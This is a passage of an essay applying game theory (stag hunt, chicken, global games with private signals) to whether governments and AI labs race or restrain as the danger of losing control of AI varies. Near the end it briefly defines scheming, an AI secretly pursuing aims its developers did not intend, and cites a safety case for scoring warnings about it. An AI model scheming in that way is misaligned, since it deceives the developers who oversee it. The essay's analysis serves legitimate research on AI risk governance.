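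Talk can prevent the race only if both states expect the messages to mean something. If each expects the other to ignore the messages, neither has a reason to heed them, and the race is certain again.

Baliga and Sjöström find all three kinds of talk in history. They suggest that Britain's proposal to pause battleship building before the First World War was sincere and that Hitler's naval agreement of 1935 was not. Their third example is Ronald Reagan's harsh language about the Soviet Union, which came before successful arms control. They chose these cases with hindsight, so the examples illustrate the model but don't test it.

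The model applies to doubts about what a rival wants. Baliga and Sjöström say that talk cannot solve Schelling's problem if a faulty warning system causes it. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), they also report Acharya and Ramsay's finding that communication might not defuse tensions in a global game. Two governments that are unsure how dangerous AI is would need to share evidence as well as intentions, and they might have different reasons to be honest about the evidence than about their intentions.

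### Temptation and fear in a global game

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel 2008; final journal version 2010) uses a global game. Two armed groups play what economists call an exit game, deciding in each period whether to keep the peace or attack. While both keep the peace, they receive its benefits and the game continues. If either attacks, the game ends and each group receives a fixed payoff for the war that follows.

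V is the value of lasting peace to each group. A group that attacks a peaceful rival gets F, and the victim gets S. If both attack at once, each gets W, where F > W > S. The predatory motive for war, F − V, is what a group gains by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive motive, W − S, is what it gains by attacking a rival that is about to attack.

If both groups know the benefits of peace exactly, peace can last whenever V is at least F. Only temptation matters, because neither group expects a surprise attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then let the benefits vary a little from period to period and give each group a private, slightly inaccurate reading of them. As the variation and the errors shrink towards zero, peace between equal groups can last only if

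V > F + W − S.

Fear now matters as much as temptation, even though surprise attacks on a peaceful group almost never happen. This is risk dominance again, where the payoff from restraint is the whole future value of peace.

More weapons make war worse for everyone, so F, W and S all fall. With common knowledge, a lower F always makes peace easier. With private readings, whether peace becomes easier also depends on how much worse war becomes for a group taken by surprise. Suppose lasting peace is worth 12 to each group.

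| Weapons | F | W | S | V needed with common knowledge | V needed with private readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Intermediate | 7 | 3 | −3 | 7 | 13 |
| Nuclear | −95 | −98 | −100 | −95 | −93 |

With few weapons, peace can last. At intermediate levels of weaponry, attacking is less tempting but a surprise attack is much worse for the victim, and peace collapses if the groups have private readings. With nuclear weapons, peace can last again because striking first gains almost nothing. Chassang and Padro i Miquel offer this as a reason why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the Cold War from becoming open war, while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. The numbers in the table are invented, and the pattern depends on how damage increases as the groups acquire more weapons.

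Private readings never rule out war in this model, because staying peaceful against an attacker is always worse than attacking too, however valuable peace would be. There is therefore no dominance region for restraint, and it is always an equilibrium for both sides to attack whatever their readings. The condition determines only whether peace is also possible.

### Unequal strength and late intervention

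If the groups have different payoffs, peace can last when V is above both groups' F and

(V − F₁)(V − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂).

With common knowledge, inequality can only harm peace, because it makes attacking more tempting for the stronger group. With private readings, inequality can help peace. Suppose V is 12 and two equal groups each have an F of 8, a W of 4 and an S of −1. The left side is 16 and the right side is 25, so they fight. If one group becomes much stronger, its F, W and S might be 10, 9 and 8, while the weaker group's are 2, −4 and −5. The left side rises to 20 and the right side falls to 1, so peace holds. The stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker one gains little by striking first against a group it can't defeat.

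The weaker group still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive. If the stronger group's F rose above 12, it would attack out of temptation alone. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that trying to make two hostile groups equally strong may be a mistake, and that limited superiority on one side may keep the peace better.

They find a similar reversal for peacekeepers who arrive after a war has started. With common knowledge, expecting a late intervention always makes war more likely, because the intervention would shorten the conflict an attacker faces. With private readings, the intervention also limits what a victim can lose, so each group has less reason to strike first out of fear.

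Whether a promise to intervene helps peace depends on how the war would develop. Suppose peacekeepers would impose a settlement worth 3 a year to each group. In a given year of war, a group that had attacked first would get 1, groups that had attacked at the same time would get 0 each, and a victim of surprise would get −4. Promising to intervene before that year helps peace if the settlement is worth less than the first attacker's payoff plus the payoff from simultaneous attack, minus the victim's payoff. Here that total is 1 + 0 − (−4) = 5, so the promise helps. If victims could hit back and were getting −1 by then, the total would be 2, and the promise would harm peace. Intervention therefore suits wars in which the side that struck first keeps increasing its advantage.

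### Chicken

In all these models, a side that expects its rival to race has more reason to race, whereas in the game of chicken it has less. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The choices in chicken are strategic substitutes, meaning that each becomes less attractive the more others make it.

Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, use one set of payoffs for both games. With suitable numbers, A's payoffs are:

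| | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| A races alone | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| A restrains alone | −1 | −0.4 |
| Both race | −0.7 | −0.7 |

A joint race is equally bad in both columns. In the stag hunt, restraining alone is even worse, so A does what its rival does. In chicken, A would rather restrain alone than join a race, but it would also rather race alone than restrain together. In each of chicken's two stable equilibria, one side races and the other restrains.

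Reassurance helps in a stag hunt but backfires in chicken, because in chicken a government that is confident of its rival's restraint has a reason to race. A reputation for hostility also has opposite effects in the two games. In Baliga and Sjöström's example with independent motives, the side known to be less hostile becomes quicker to race in a stag hunt because it feels more threatened. In chicken it becomes quicker to back down, which emboldens the other side. In a separate paper, they found that hawkish outsiders can provoke a conflict in a stag hunt by spreading fear. Hawkish outsiders can't do this in chicken, but pacifists can prevent a conflict by persuading one side to back down.

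Small private errors do less to narrow a game of chicken to a single outcome than they do in a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, the contagion that leads to one outcome depends on each government's fear that its rival is slightly readier to race. In chicken, a government that is almost ready to race would do so if it thought its rival was likely to back down, but when the two sides' private information is closely related, it expects a rival much like itself. If the rivals are evenly matched, neither of the outcomes in which one side races and the other backs down is risk-dominant, and both can survive however small the errors are. There is again a single outcome if everyone knows that one side is clearly more hostile, or if the independent part of their motives varies enough.

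In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström later used a bargaining model to ask which kind of conflict to expect. Two countries can each seize part of a disputed territory, and if only one does, the other can concede or fight. When war would be very damaging, the game has strategic substitutes, since a country that expects its rival to seize territory would rather concede than seize territory itself. When war would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, choices are strategic complements, provided each extra piece of territory is worth less than the last. Baliga and Sjöström present the Cold War as a series of chicken games. Khrushchev agreed that Berlin was not worth a war to the Soviet Union either, but told an American visitor that "you are the ones that have to cross a frontier".

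They add that the link between costly war and chicken depends on the other side being able to concede. If a surprise attack led straight to war, a costly war and a large first-mover advantage could produce strategic complements instead.

### When the danger would strike both sides

The point about fear also applies to AI, even though weapons are built to hurt the other side and a loss of control over AI might hurt both. In the restrain/race table, V is θ, F and W are 0, and S is θ − 1. Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition becomes θ > 1 − θ, so the threshold is again 1/2.

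Their finding about intermediate weapons depends on one side doing more damage to the other. In that row of the table, peace was worth 12 but needed to be worth 13. If a new danger takes 2 from each side's payoff whenever either attacks, F, W and S all fall by 2, the value needed drops to 11, and peace can last. A loss that falls equally on both sides reduces the temptation to attack without giving either a new reason to strike first.

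But if one country racing is enough to put both in full danger, a government that holds back alone does not reduce the danger it faces. Racing can then remain the best reply to a racing rival at every danger level, so both countries racing remains an equilibrium, as constant attack does in the exit game.

Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier also starts from rivalry, but a shared danger can stop it. In the example where 5 per cent of states were committed racers, suppose the danger lowered every state's payoff from racing by 0.05 and both sides knew this. No state would then be committed to racing, and joint restraint would be possible. But a leader who privately dismissed the danger would ignore that reduction. If more than about one leader in six did so, regardless of their other motives, a race would again be certain. Even strong public evidence of danger might therefore fail to prevent a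 race if each government doubts that the other's leader believes it.

The finding on unequal strength applies only partly to AI. A government with a secure lead in AI has less to lose by restraining alone, but its lead does not protect it from a disaster caused by its rival's systems. A closer parallel is between peacekeepers and a promise to share technology with a government that held back and fell behind. That promise would raise S without making it more tempting to race alone.

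A shared danger could also turn a stag hunt into a game of chicken. If two hurried programmes were far more dangerous than one, a government might prefer falling behind to joining a race. If it also preferred leading alone to both holding back, stronger evidence of danger could make one government back down while the other kept racing.

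## At what level of AI danger would governments restrain rather than race?

The restrain/race table measures danger in units of what a government loses by holding back alone, which no engineer can measure. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, builds a game around a quantity people at least argue about, the chance p that whoever wins the race to superintelligence then loses control of it.

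### Winning, losing and catastrophe

If neither government races, nothing happens and both get 0. A government that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. With probability 1 − p the winner keeps control of its AI and gains W, while the loser, now at the winner's mercy, loses ℓ. With probability p the winner loses control and both governments lose d. A's expected payoffs are:

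| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0 | −(1 − p)ℓ − pd |
| A races | (1 − p)W − pd | (1 − p)(W − ℓ)/2 − pd |

The post assumes that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. If W and ℓ are both 1, d is 9 and p is 20 per cent, A gets:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0 | −2.6 |
| A races | −1 | −1.8 |

A should restrain if B restrains and race if B races, so this is a stag hunt. If p were 5 per cent, the payoff from racing alone would be 0.5 instead of −1. Racing would then be A's best choice whatever B did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

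Joint restraint is an equilibrium when racing alone doesn't pay, which means when p is at least

W / (W + d).

The cutoff is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The post replies to two people who think a race is unavoidable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that arms control would be "extremely unstable" around the arrival of superintelligence, because a country a few months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, wrote in 2026 that deterrence fails unless p is "well north of 50%". The post argues that the cutoff reaches 50 per cent only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. It adds that ℓ does not appear in the formula because a government whose rival is holding back can't be defeated, so the fear of defeat can't turn the stag hunt into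 a prisoner's dilemma.

Some heads of AI companies talk as if they were in a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin*. These statements don't commit them to anything, and neither man runs a government.

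### How much trust restraint requires

The loss from defeat does affect how much A must trust B. Racing against a restrained rival costs A pd − (1 − p)W, and restraining against a racing rival costs it (1 − p)(W + ℓ)/2. A should restrain if it thinks B's restraint is likelier than the second cost divided by the sum of the two. With W = 1 and d = 9, the required probabilities are:

| Danger p | If ℓ = 1 | If ℓ = 9 |
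|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 40% | 17% | 50% |
| 90% | 1% | 6% |

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state needs less trust in its rival when the gap between joint restraint and a joint race is wider. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. In this game, a wider gap lowers the trust needed when it widens because catastrophe is worse, but not when it widens because defeat is worse. A government that fears defeat more gains more from a treaty, but it also loses more if its rival breaks it. At a danger of 20 per cent, raising ℓ from 1 to 9 widens the gap from 1.8 to 5, yet the trust that A needs rises from 44 to 80 per cent.

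### Adding private warnings

The post gives both governments the same p. Suppose instead that each has its own test result, equal to the true p plus a small independent error, and that all values of p were equally likely beforehand. The figures below are a new, unpublished calculation that applies the elimination argument to the post's payoffs.

As before, a government whose reading is exactly at a common threshold sees an even chance that its rival will race, so it should restrain only if restraint is risk-dominant. With A = (3W + ℓ)/2, that requires p to be above

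A / (A + d).

| Loss from catastrophe d | Loss from defeat ℓ | Joint restraint is an equilibrium above | Restraint is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 40% |
| 99 | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 99 | 99 | 1% | 34% |

W is 1 throughout. Fear of defeat doesn't change the first cutoff but can raise the second a lot. If a government thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe, the second cutoff never drops below 1/3, however bad the catastrophe. So Aschenbrenner and Ash have a point that the post's cutoff leaves out. Fear of defeat doesn't make joint restraint impossible, but when evidence is private it can stop two governments from choosing it.

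The elimination works as before. If ℓ = 1, d = 9 and each reading has a typical error of two percentage points, racing is dominant for a government with a reading below 10 per cent. Since each government knows that its rival will race below 10 per cent, it must also race below about 12.1 per cent. Repeating this reasoning raises the threshold to 13.4 per cent, then 14.3, and so on up to 17.3. With smaller errors, the limit rises towards 18.2 per cent.

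Two governments with precise readings of 15 per cent would therefore race. Each would lose 1.35 on average, although each would get 0 if both restrained. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. Estimates just above 10 per cent would satisfy the post's condition but would be too low for restraint under private evidence, unless catastrophe is much more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

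### Would any warning make a government stop alone?

In this game, a government that is certain its rival is racing will race too, for any p below 1. Holding back alone doesn't reduce the danger, because only the winner's AI matters and somebody is going to win. Racing too gives A an even chance of winning if the AI stays under control. That chance is worth (1 − p)(W + ℓ)/2, which is positive for any p below 1.

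Elimination therefore cannot start from high levels of danger. With ℓ = 1 and d = 9, it is an equilibrium for both governments to restrain above 18 per cent, and also for both to race whatever the evidence. Two governments that were 90 per cent sure of disaster could still race, each because the other was racing.

That second equilibrium is fragile when danger is high. At 90 per cent, a government would restrain if it saw even a 2 per cent chance that its rival would. A small cost of racing would also remove the equilibrium. If racing costs each government 0.05 in money and effort, restraint becomes dominant when p is above 95 per cent. Elimination then leaves a single threshold of about 17.3 per cent when the errors are tiny, even if both governments think a danger of 95 per cent is very unlikely.

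The post's author suggests another route in a comment. If the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, a government that joins a race adds to the danger, and at high enough values of p it would rather stay out. Let r be the chance that the loser's AI gets far enough to pose an independent risk of its own, also equal to p. When W = ℓ, holding back alone is better than joining a race once the extra danger, rpd, is greater than ℓ. With W = ℓ = 1 and d = 9:

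| Chance r that the loser's AI adds its own risk | Restraint is dominant above | Threshold with tiny private errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 18.2%, but racing at every reading is also an equilibrium |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 16.0% |
| 0.5 | 22.2% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 10.5% |

In the bottom row, where each racer adds a full independent risk, racing is dominant below 10 per cent and restraint is dominant above 11.1 per cent. Governments need to guess what their rivals will do only in the narrow range between those thresholds, so private evidence hardly matters.

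Fear of defeat can also undo this. Even with r = 1, restraint is dominant at some level of danger only if defeat is less bad than catastrophe. If ℓ rises to 4, restraint is dominant only above 33 per cent. If ℓ equals d, it is never dominant. Katzke and Futerman describe a government in this position. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if it does not. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds.

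If losing the race does a government very little harm, the game can instead become chicken. With r = 1 and ℓ = 0, this happens when p is between 5.3 and 10 per cent. In that range, a government would rather stay out of a race than join it, but would still rather race alone than have both governments restrain.

The size of r depends on which danger a government has in mind. The post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, which makes r zero. For accidents with less capable systems along the way, r would be higher, because they could happen in either country. But if both countries use similar methods with the same hidden flaw, their systems may fail together, and a second racer adds less danger than it would if the risks were independent.

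### Why a bigger disaster might deter nobody

Published models of the AI race mostly give both sides the same information about the danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) state this assumption in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived harm from hurrying exceeds the advantage of being first. They expect countries to keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate that are "grounded in a common knowledge of the global risks". Their model does not cover the case where countries lack that knowledge.

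Tan (2026) is more pessimistic, and claims in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the disaster does not delay deployment at all. The first country to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if its AI is safe. The AI is safe with probability π, which grows with the time spent on research. If it is unsafe, leader and follower both lose D. A country deploys once leading is better than following, and D cancels out of that comparison because it is subtracted from both payoffs. If the winner takes everything, the country deploys once V reaches I/π.

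Suppose I is 1 and π is 80 per cent. A country will then deploy to get ahead of its rival once the prize is worth 1.25. If it compared deployment with nothing happening, it would wait until the prize was worth 3.5 when D is 9, or 26 when D is 99. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where countries deploy although they expect to end up worse off. The region grows as the disaster gets worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find something similar in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where firms in a large enough market race even though they expect to be worse off if they reach their goal.

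The same cancellation occurs in the right-hand column of the post's table, where B races and A faces the danger either way. Tan's result depends on leaving out the left-hand column. His game begins with a race already under way, and a country that waits expects its rival to deploy. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war deters it. If both AI powers could wait, the prospect of a worse disaster would deter them too.

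In Tan's model, the chance of disaster affects when countries deploy, but the size of the disaster does not. If π falls from 80 to 50 per cent, the winner is less likely to collect the prize, so the prize has to reach 2 rather than 1.25 before anyone deploys. Private signals about D would therefore change nothing, while private signals about π would leave each country guessing how soon the other would move. Adding the option of joint restraint would make a larger difference, because a government would then have a reason to care how alarmed its rival was.

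Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. In the post's game with private signals, the threshold for restraint would fall from 18 to under 10 per cent if an accident convinced both governments that catastrophe was 19 times, rather than nine times, as bad as winning is good. The effect of an accident depends on whether each government still thinks the other might stop.

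Tan's point about overconfidence holds in both models. A country that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's sees winning as a way to prevent disaster, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the post's game, with W = ℓ = 1 and d = 9, suppose each government puts the danger at 15 per cent if it wins and 25 per cent if its rival wins. If both instead used the average, 20 per cent, each would need 44 per cent trust in the other, and both would restrain. With their own estimates, each needs 71 per cent trust, and both race. Given these estimates, a worse catastrophe strengthens each government's reason to join a race rather than leave it to its rival.

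Tan's remedies are to make whoever deploys an unsafe AI pay for it in advance and to share the prize. In the example with D = 9, the loser would have to receive 39 per cent of the prize for countries to wait as long as is best for them jointly. Sharing also works in the post's game, because it reduces both the gain from winning and the loss from defeat. Halving both lowers the private-evidence threshold from 18 to 10 per cent.

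### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the post's conclusion and adds a reason for a state to pause alone. In its model, a state that pauses takes every precaution but may still reach superintelligence first. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. The paper bases that figure on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The payoff is 1 for winning safely, 0 for losing safely if the winner takes everything, and −C for both states if control is lost.

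If two equal states both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one of them pauses, it still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and a win by the careful state is safe. The chance of catastrophe drops to about 12 per cent. That is a small reduction, but if C is large enough it is worth more than the better odds of winning. Under their main assumptions, the choices of two equal states are:

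| Cost of losing control C | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race ("Preemption") |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause ("Trust") |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |

Their fourth world, "Subversion", appears when one state is ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because that is its best chance of catching up. By their formulas, if the leader would win 88 per cent of evenly run races, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause. A lead this large also eliminates the "Trust" world, in which the states have to guess which of two outcomes to expect.

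The thresholds depend heavily on how uncertain the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also write this uncertainty as σ, but it is unrelated to errors in private signals. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes speed less decisive and lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage by 30 per cent instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

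Both states in this model know C exactly. Roussel and colleagues expect differing beliefs about C to matter but leave them to future work. If each state instead had a precise private estimate, applying the even-chance test to the model's payoffs would give two equal states a single threshold at a C of about 2.9 (again a new calculation). Racing at every estimate would not be an equilibrium, because a state with an estimate above 8.9 would pause even if its rival raced. Private evidence would therefore determine whether states race or pause in the "Trust" world, and they would pause over most of its range because 2.9 is near the bottom.

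This result depends on the assumption that a careful state can still win. A government that stopped work completely could not win, so its pause would not make the rival's victory less likely or safer. Roussel and colleagues' "pause" is closer to slow, careful development than to a full halt.

They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes between 2023 and 2025. It shows growing concern among researchers, the public and some officials, but it can't show what the leaders of the two main AI powers believe or how worried each thinks the other is.

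### Racing, pacing or either

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their development speed at any time. The firms maximise profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm is level with safety research or behind it. While that firm is ahead, a disaster that would end both firms' profits may strike at any moment. Racing means developing at top speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety research.

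A year of development at top speed adds α to the growth rate of a firm's own profits and takes β from its rival's. If a firm slows from racing to pacing while its rival keeps racing, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down too, it gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because it no longer suffers from the rival's extra progress. These are the two cutoffs in their main theorem. When the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between the cutoffs both are equilibria, and above (1 − g)α only pacing is. (Their theorem uses a weighted average when the hazard varies, and covers equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race but not to its history.)

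If α is 0.8, β is 0.4 and safety advances at half of top speed, the cutoffs are hazards of 0.2 and 0.4 a year, or about an 18 and a 33 per cent chance of disaster in each year spent ahead of safety. Both cutoffs fall if safety advances faster, because a firm that paces gives up less.

Unlike in the post's game, a high enough danger rules out an endless race here. When the leading firm slows down, neither firm is ahead of safety until the rival catches up, so both gain some time without risk. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leader values that time more than the part of its lead it loses. Racing forever is then no longer a best reply to a rival that races forever. This doesn't establish that restraint is dominant, because pacing might not be the best reply to the rival's other strategies.

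Both firms know the hazard, how far safety has advanced and what the other has built. If they had private estimates of the hazard instead, there would probably be a threshold between the two cutoffs, as in the simpler games. But the theorem for those games can't be applied directly, because firms that move repeatedly learn from each other. A firm that slowed down would reveal that its evidence pointed to danger, which might persuade its rival to slow down too.

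### Hidden capabilities and unseen stops

In one extension by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm's newest model stays secret for a fixed time before release, and it brings risk and profit only once released. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race in secret and build a lead that its rival never closes.

How much secrecy an agreement can survive depends on the danger. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Between the two, pacing can survive delays only up to a limit. With the same figures as before and a discount rate of 0.5 a year, that limit is about two months for a hazard of 0.21, eleven months for 0.25 and two years for 0.3. Whatever the delay, both firms racing is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the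 delay by working inside the companies.

This secrecy differs from private evidence of danger because the firms know exactly how likely a disaster is and are unsure only of what their rival has built. A government unsure of both the danger and its rival's progress would have to ask whether the rival was cheating and whether it still saw a reason not to cheat.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop development only permanently. The danger comes from further development, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, they avoid the stag hunt's bad outcome. In any equilibrium, neither firm continues past the point where the danger outweighs the extra profit it could make even if its rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and choose to stop too.

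Competition still raises the level of hazard at which firms stop. In one example, a firm with no serious rival would stop when the hazard reached about 0.43, while two closely matched firms may continue until it reaches 0.8.

The argument fails if firms cannot easily see each other stop. The first firm to stop then falls behind while its rival keeps racing, unaware that it has stopped. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. Learning of it sooner does not always help, because each firm may then be tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

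It also breaks down if each firm suspects the other might be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh study a version where each firm would be willing to stop from the beginning if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race forever. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Private evidence about the danger could have a similar effect even if both firms were known to be rational. A government that stopped after an alarming test could not be sure that its rival would follow, because the rival's own tests might have been reassuring. The stop would give the rival some reason to worry, but how much would depend on whether the rival believed the government had really stopped out of fear of the technology.

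## Would a government share evidence of danger, and would its rival believe it?

Suppose governments A and B each have a private reading of 0.4, with typical errors of 0.1. On private evidence alone, both race. If A now proves its reading to B, B knows everything A's choice depends on. B estimates the danger at 0.4, so if A restrains, B does better by restraining too, and A can count on that. Joint restraint and a joint race are now both possible, even though B has revealed nothing. At this reading, A might gain by sharing and cannot lose, as long as the two governments end up in an equilibrium. With readings of 0.6, they would have restrained anyway, and sharing would make a joint race possible again.

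All of this requires B to believe A. A government that holds back gains 1 if its rival does too, so it wants its rival to be worried. If it also gains something from its rival's restraint when it races, it wants the rival worried whatever it plans to do. A government with a reading of −0.2 would then like to report 0.7. B knows this, so it learns little from an unsupported report. Messages that don't directly affect payoffs have the same weakness in models of arms races, but B can sometimes check evidence of danger, unlike a statement of intentions.

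### Warnings that look like manipulation

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this suspicion to two competing AI labs. Each lab has a private early warning system. The lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab.

The first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after the conditions that produced it have changed. Each lab fears losing its position in the race, so it requires too high a level of risk before it will act. As a result, the labs don't act jointly on safety even when the warnings are compelling. The outcome resembles the joint race at danger levels between 0 and 1/2 in the restrain/race game.

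Officials could fall into a similar trap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes tracking the danger with the methods intelligence agencies use to detect an impending attack, and holds that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. But a government could make the risk a priority at 5 per cent and still race at 10 per cent, because setting up a warning system is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind.

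The second result in the early-warning model is that a lab can undermine trust in its evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. Suppose a lab runs ten tests, each with a typical error of 0.1, and publishes only the most alarming result. That result will be about 0.15 too high on average, and a rival that knew about the ten tests could subtract 0.15. But if the rival doesn't know whether the lab ran one test or a hundred, the right correction could be anything from 0 to 0.25. A lab that honestly published its only test would then face the same suspicion as one that had picked the most alarming of a hundred.

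The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. The restrain/race game illustrates one possible reason. If both governments' tests have errors of 0.1, two honest readings typically differ by about 0.14. If B has measured 0.3 and A reports 0.7, B has good reason to doubt A, because honest errors would produce so large a gap less than 1 per cent of the time. If B's own error were 0.5, B would need A's evidence more but be less able to check it, because the same gap would be unremarkable and B couldn't tell whether A was exaggerating.

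The paper also examines how well current warning systems resist this kind of gaming. It offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and scheming is when an AI secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. If rivals agreed on such a procedure in advance, each would have less freedom to present its results in the most frightening way.

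### What a verified warning gives away

Even a warning that nobody doubts can backfire. Dangerous abilities tend to appear in the most advanced models, so a lab that proves it has found one also hints to its rivals how advanced its models are. Ding (2026) analyzes the consequences for two labs in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

Lab A tests its model and privately learns whether the model has a dangerous capability. If it does, A has evidence that anyone can verify, and can publish it or keep it private. A can't fake such evidence. A also knows whether it has reached an advanced stage of research, and how much of a burden outside validation or removing sensitive details would be if it published a report. A published warning lets defenders protect themselves, for instance by patching software. Lab B sees whether A has issued a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates.

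B's gain from accelerating after a warning is v − c − h, where v is the value of catching up, which is larger if A is advanced, c is the ordinary cost of going faster, and h is the extra risk now that B knows the danger is real. In Ding's numerical example, v is 10 if A is advanced and 0 if it isn't, while c and h are 3 each. B therefore accelerates if it thinks A is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced. Without any news about A, B would expect to lose 1.4 by accelerating, so it would keep to its plan.

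In the example, 70 per cent of the labs that find a danger are advanced, so learning of a randomly chosen finding would make B accelerate. Ding proves that voluntary warnings sometimes make B accelerate exactly when a randomly chosen finding would. If h were 4 instead of 3, B would need to be 70 per cent sure, and no warning would speed it up. A severe enough danger deters B, but in the example the news of A's progress outweighs the danger.

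If B accelerates, an advanced lab loses 3, because B could close its lead, while any other lab loses 1. Suppose reporting is worth 4 to A before costs, and the cost of a report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If B accelerated after every warning, an advanced lab would report only when its cost was below 1, while the others would report at any cost below 3. Advanced labs would then issue only 44 per cent of the warnings, too few to make acceleration worthwhile for B. If B never accelerated, both kinds of lab would report equally often and advanced labs would issue 70 per cent of the warnings, so B would want to accelerate.

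So in the only equilibrium with any warnings, B accelerates after 61 per cent of them. Advanced labs report 18 per cent of their dangerous findings and the others report 28 per cent. Advanced labs then issue 60 per cent of the warnings, which leaves B indifferent between accelerating and not. A lab whose report would cost 3 publishes its evidence unless it is advanced.

### Rewards and confidential reports

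A government might pay labs to report, or protect them from liability if they do. Most of the 4 in the example comes from such a reward, since A's own stake in preventing an accident is worth only 0.75. Ding varies the reward:

| Reward for reporting | Dangerous findings that labs report | Warnings after which B accelerates | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
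| 1.725 | 13% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |

The numbers are invented, and the changes are small beside an accident risk of 3.6 per cent without warnings. But they show why a larger reward can be worse. It persuades more advanced labs to report, and B responds by accelerating more often, which drives some of them back into silence. In the first three rows, advanced labs issue 60 per cent of the warnings each time. A regulator who looked only at the published warnings would see more of them, equally well supported and from the same mix of labs, and could miss that the race had sped up. (If rivals differ in how costly they find acceleration, the advanced share does rise with the reward, though by less than it would if they never adjusted.)

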